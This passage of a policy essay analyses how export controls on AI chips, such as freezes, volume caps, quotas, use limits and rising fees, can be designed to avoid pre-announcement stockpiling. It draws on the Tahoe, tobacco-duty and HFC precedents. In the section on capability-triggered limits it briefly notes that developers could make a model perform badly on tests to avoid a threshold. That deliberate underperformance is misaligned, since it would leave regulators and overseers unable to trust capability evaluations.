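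Landowners demanded compensation for a temporary freeze on development, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002) that such a freeze does not automatically require it. Justice Stevens reasoned that if planners had to pay for every freeze, some would rush their work and others would stop using freezes, which would give landowners a reason to "develop their property quickly before a comprehensive plan can be enacted". The court left open compensation in particular cases and accepted that freezes lasting more than a year might deserve special scepticism.

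The Tahoe freeze also shows that temporary measures can last longer than planned. The agency was supposed to adopt its plan by June 1983 but took until April 1984, and a court then blocked the plan until 1987. By the dissenting justices' count, owners could not build for almost six years. Some states set time limits to prevent this, with Oregon allowing 120 days plus one six-month extension and California allowing two years in total.

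The freeze also came with warning, as a lower court found that almost everyone in the area had known since the late 1970s that a crackdown was coming. The agency passed the freeze two months before it took effect, although the 1980 agreement was already limiting building permits. Owners may not have rushed to build anyway, since they typically held a lot for 25 years before building a home.

BIS could stop approving chip export licences for a few months while it finishes a rule. This needs no new technical definitions if the chips already require a licence. The freeze should have a fixed end date, because BIS has less reason to finish the rule once it has stopped the sales it worries about.

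### Volume caps

A volume cap limits total sales regardless of demand. The rule on H200-class chips in the Federal Register (2026) limits the computing power an exporter can send to China and Macau to 50% of what it has shipped to US customers for use in the United States. The cap applies to each chip model separately, so an exporter can send one H200 to China for every two it has shipped to US customers.

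The exporter must also certify that the sales won't delay American orders or take manufacturing capacity away from chips for American users. The rule covers only chips already on sale in the United States when BIS published it, so Nvidia can't gain an allowance by designing a new chip for China.

The cap counts sales from the day the chip first went on sale in the United States, so a large allowance can build up. Suppose American customers had bought a million H200s before the rule and bought 20,000 a month afterwards. Chinese customers could receive 500,000 immediately but only 10,000 a month after that. If they feared the US government would change its mind, they would want all 500,000 at once. A monthly or yearly cap would prevent this.

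The H200 cap has barely been tested, because Beijing's import limits held back deliveries. If the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong in early November count towards the cap, American customers must have received at least 1.2 million for the sales to be legal.

### Rules on use as well as purchase

A ban on sales does nothing about chips already in storage, but a stockpile becomes less valuable if buyers expect a later rule to restrict how they can use those chips.

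Suppose a ban is certain, and *d* is the probability that the buyer will lose the use of its stock. If unusable chips have no resale value, a chip in hand is worth (1 − *d*)*v*, and buying ahead is no longer profitable once *d* reaches 1 − *c*/*v*. That threshold is 50% when substitutes cost twice as much as the chip, and 82% when they cost 5.5 times as much, as with the highest grey-market prices for B300 servers.

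The H200 rule already includes some conditions on use. Exporters must give BIS a list of remote users based in China and several other countries. They must also verify that cloud companies using the chips won't pass on models trained with those chips to undisclosed customers without permission. These conditions apply only to chips sold under the new licences, not to older stock.

Draft treaties on AI would cover existing chips too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments find existing AI chips through company reports, intelligence, electricity use and inspections. Owners would have to keep any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, in a monitored facility. A firm with 608,000 H100s, the number it would want in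 the earlier example if the odds of a ban were even, would have to split them into 38,000 groups to avoid monitoring.

The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, which 16 H100s would need two years to complete at full speed. It would also cap further training at 10²³ calculations for models that existed before the agreement. A developer that rushed to finish a model could keep it, but could not improve it much through more training.

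Other proposals focus on tracking chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a registry that would give each advanced chip a unique ID and track it from manufacture to destruction. Al Ramiah and colleagues also include a global registry in their plan.

A registry is most reliable for chips made after it starts. Chips that owners have already hidden or smuggled are much harder to find, and years of public negotiation would give governments and companies time to hide more. Even declared chips would keep much of their value under Scher and colleagues' treaty, because owners could still use them to run existing models. So the prospect of such a treaty would reduce stockpiling but not end it.

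### Quotas based on past purchases

Officials can give each buyer a quota based on what it bought before the announcement. The Tahoe agreement did this for building permits by barring cities and counties from issuing more in 1981, 1982 or 1983 than they had in 1978. If builders were already hurrying in 1978 because they expected restrictions, even that baseline may have been too high.

A baseline period that falls after the announcement rewards people for increasing the activity the government wants to reduce. The Kigali Amendment, a 2016 agreement to phase down HFC refrigerants, set China's baseline at its average use in 2020–2022, plus an allowance for older refrigerants that HFCs were replacing. China had to hold its use at that level from 2024 and cut it by 10% by 2029, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *China's emissions of climate-harming refrigerants*. Using an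 extra tonne of HFCs in each of the three baseline years would have raised the limit by a tonne in every year from 2024 to 2028.

The resulting baseline lets China increase its HFC use by up to 15%, according to VASA's *China's HFC emissions exceed 20 per cent of global total*. This is evidence that the baseline is generous, but it doesn't prove that anyone inflated it on purpose, because the allowance for older refrigerants would have left some room to grow anyway.

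The evidence of manipulation is better for a related scheme, which gave refrigerant factories carbon credits for destroying HFC-23, a polluting by-product. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, describes how factories varied the amount of HFC-23 they produced to earn credits. A UN panel found that the scheme's baselines may have been too high.

The British tobacco limits are harder to exploit because they last only a few months. In 2024, releasing 100 extra cigarettes during the baseline year let a company release about 15 more before the duty rise. Companies would have much more reason to inflate a chip quota that lasted for years, so its baseline period should end before the first leak or official hint.

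But baselines become outdated quickly in AI. If a firm's needs double every year, a quota based on its purchases two years ago covers a quarter of what it needs today. A new laboratory with no past purchases might get no quota at all. Officials could raise all quotas by the same percentage each year, which allows for growth without rewarding firms for recent purchases.

### Gradual tightening

Buying ahead saves money only if the cost of scarcity rises faster than the carrying cost. With the carrying cost of 0.4 used earlier, holding a chip for a year adds 49% to its cost. If an export fee raises the chip's price smoothly by 30% over that year, the buyer does better to wait, but if the price jumps by 30% on a known date, buying shortly before then saves money. Small, frequent increases therefore cause less stockpiling than a few large ones.

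Between 1993 and 1999, Britain was committed to raising tobacco duties each year by at least 3% above inflation on average, and from July 1997 by at least 5%, according to HMRC's *Historical Tobacco Duty rates*. With an annual carrying cost of 24% and no inflation, a 3% rise would justify buying about six weeks ahead. Companies could still gain by releasing stock before each rise, but not by holding years of supply.

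The drawback of gradual tightening is that it is slow. When the carrying cost is 0.4, a fee that rises slowly enough to prevent stockpiling takes at least 1.7 years to double the cost of a chip. If the carrying cost is only 0.1, because the buyer expects no access to better chips, doubling it takes nearly seven years.

Officials have less control over prices if they tighten a quota instead, because the price then depends on demand. Chinese prices for HFC-32, a common refrigerant, rose steadily in 2024 and 2025. The government then raised the total HFC production quota for 2026 by 5,963 tonnes, partly to stabilise prices, according to CHEAA, a Chinese appliance industry association. The increase was less than 1%, but buyers may now expect the government to raise the quota again whenever prices rise. That would give them less reason to stockpile or to switch to other refrigerants.

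### Limits triggered by a measured capability

A restriction can take effect when AI models reach a certain capability instead of on a fixed date. Buyers then cannot plan purchases for the last month before it starts, and a firm that expects sudden bans to be rare may have no reason to keep a reserve. But developers publish test results, so buyers can see models approaching the threshold and start buying then.

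The forest owners who cut their trees to keep woodpeckers away were responding to an older restriction that depended on a measured condition. AI developers have more control over the evidence than the forest owners did, because they choose what to train and can make a model perform badly on tests.

Al Ramiah and colleagues also argue that tests can't detect dangers nobody has thought of. They would use a compute limit as the main trigger and capability tests to keep that limit up to date. If a model reached a given score with less compute than the previous best, officials would lower the limit. Because the tests are imprecise, the limit would include a large safety margin.

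Someone must be able to change such a limit quickly. The European Commission can update the AI Act's compute threshold without full parliamentary approval. Under Scher and colleagues' treaty, the head of a technical agency could change thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. Quick changes give developers less warning, though a developer could still delay a threshold reduction by keeping an efficient new training method secret.

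### One chip restriction under four designs

Suppose a government wants to stop selling a chip to a firm that uses 50,000 a month and can obtain up to 100,000 extra. Substitutes cost twice as much, the carrying cost is 0.4, and buyers regard the restriction as certain once the government announces it. The comparison covers four designs:

- **Plain notice:** The ban takes effect in six months, and the firm can buy freely until then.
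- **Announcement cut-off:** During the six months, sellers can deliver only what the firm ordered before the announcement. The firm normally has three months' supply on order.
- **Purchase limit:** The firm can buy 45,000 chips a month, 90% of its usual purchases, until the ban takes effect.
- **Rising fee:** There is no ban. A fee raises the chip's cost smoothly by about 42% a year until it equals the cost of a substitute, which takes nearly two years.

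In the version with a leak, buyers learn of the plan a month before the announcement, guess its design correctly and give it a 50% chance of going ahead. The calculation includes the cost of holding chips while the firm builds its stock.

| Design | Stock when sales end, no leak | Stock when sales end, with a leak | Chips delivered after the announcement, no leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain notice | 600,000 | 600,000 | 900,000 |
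| Announcement cut-off | None | 405,000 | 150,000 |
| Purchase limit | None | 70,000 | 270,000 |
| Rising fee | None | None | 1,190,000 |

The announcement cut-off is the strictest design if the government can keep its plans secret. But after a leak, the firm can place large orders within the month and receive them over the next six. The 405,000 figure assumes that the firm must pay for whatever it orders. If it could cancel freely, it would order as much as sellers could deliver, and its stock would reach 600,000, the same as with plain notice.

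The purchase limit is more robust. After a leak, the firm can obtain only as many extra chips as sellers can deliver in one month, and it uses 30,000 of them to make up for the limit. If the substitute cost 5.5 times as much as the chip, the firm's stock would still be 70,000 under the limit but would rise to 600,000 under a cut-off, even with binding orders.

The rising fee prevents stockpiling but lets the firm receive the most chips, because sales continue for nearly two years. It could suit a government that wants to raise money or avoid disrupting the market, but it does little for one that wants to slow a rival soon.

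The results depend on the invented inputs. The table also assumes that everyone obeys the rules, but smuggling would weaken every design. The comparison leaves out rented computing.

### Choosing between them

A purchase limit seems the best choice for chips when a government has to give notice. It leaves the full six months for safety preparation, such as training inspectors or agreeing on tests, without letting developers buy another year's supply of chips. Notice without a limit gives inspectors the same six months but leaves them with more computing power to oversee.

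Enforcement is easiest when a few companies control sales. Nvidia knows its direct customers, and BIS can check its records. Limits on use are harder to enforce because inspectors need access to data centres, which may be in countries that refuse it. A cap on one supplier's sales can also fail if a foreign competitor sells a similar product, as happened when Japanese toolmakers kept selling to China.

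The purchase limit is somewhat unfair because it gives large allowances to established firms and small ones to newcomers, which may have done nothing to cause the problem. HMRC allows extra tobacco only in exceptional circumstances, such as when fire destroys stock on which a company has already paid duty. A chip regulator could reserve a small part of the total for new firms, but would then have to stop established buyers from setting up new companies to claim it. An announcement cut-off is unfair in a different way, because it rewards people with early information and enough cash to use it.

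None of these designs works well if buyers expect officials to abandon it. If a government announces a cut-off and later exempts purchases made after it, buyers will ignore the next one. Officials should therefore choose a limit they are willing to keep under pressure from companies, even if it is looser than they would like. Retrospective rules may catch people who acted early, but they also make everyone less willing to rely on current law.

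For product launches and training runs, an announcement-date cut-off is often more practical than a purchase limit, because launches and runs do not come in units that officials can ration each month. A model released after the announcement could stay on sale during the notice period but would have to comply once the rule took effect.

### What to say before a decision

Officials sometimes have to speak before they have decided anything, perhaps because a journalist has obtained a draft. A careless hint can lead firms to stockpile much more. In the earlier example, raising a firm's estimate of the probability of a ban from 10% to 50% more than quadruples the number of extra chips it wants.

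HMRC avoids most of this problem by making its announcements routine. It publishes tobacco limits for an "assumed" duty rise without confirming that there will be one, and promises to say so if it decides against limits in any year. When it moved the assumed date of the 2025 rise from 19 to 26 November, it updated the dates and allowances in *Excise Notice 85c* (2025). Companies learn little about the government's intentions from a notice they see nearly every year. BIS could likewise publish yearly purchase limits for chips just below its current thresholds, whether or not it is planning a new rule.

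If there is no such routine, officials can announce the cut-off before they announce a decision. They could say that they have not decided whether to restrict a chip, but that any restriction will also cover purchases above normal levels made after today. Buyers then have little to gain from guessing what the government will do. The warning should expire after a few months unless officials renew it, because lasting uncertainty about rules can discourage investment the government does not want to stop.

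Officials should not deny a plan that exists. A false denial might prevent one rush, but buyers would stop believing later denials, including true ones. Refusing to discuss how likely a rule is works better if officials also refuse when they have no rule planned.

Regulators need to take the same care when they suspend a rule. When BIS suspended its rule on subsidiaries in November 2025, it said in the Federal Register that the restrictions would return on 10 November 2026 "absent a future extension". BIS could have suspended the rule only for purchases up to the previous year's level, which would have kept ordinary trade going without encouraging a rush to buy.

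Officials can still consult openly while a freeze or purchase limits are in force. The Supreme Court noted that the Tahoe freeze allowed the planning agency to hear comments and criticism from landowners before it chose a plan. A chip regulator could publish its options, ask companies what each would cost and set a date for its decision, without revealing which option it prefers.
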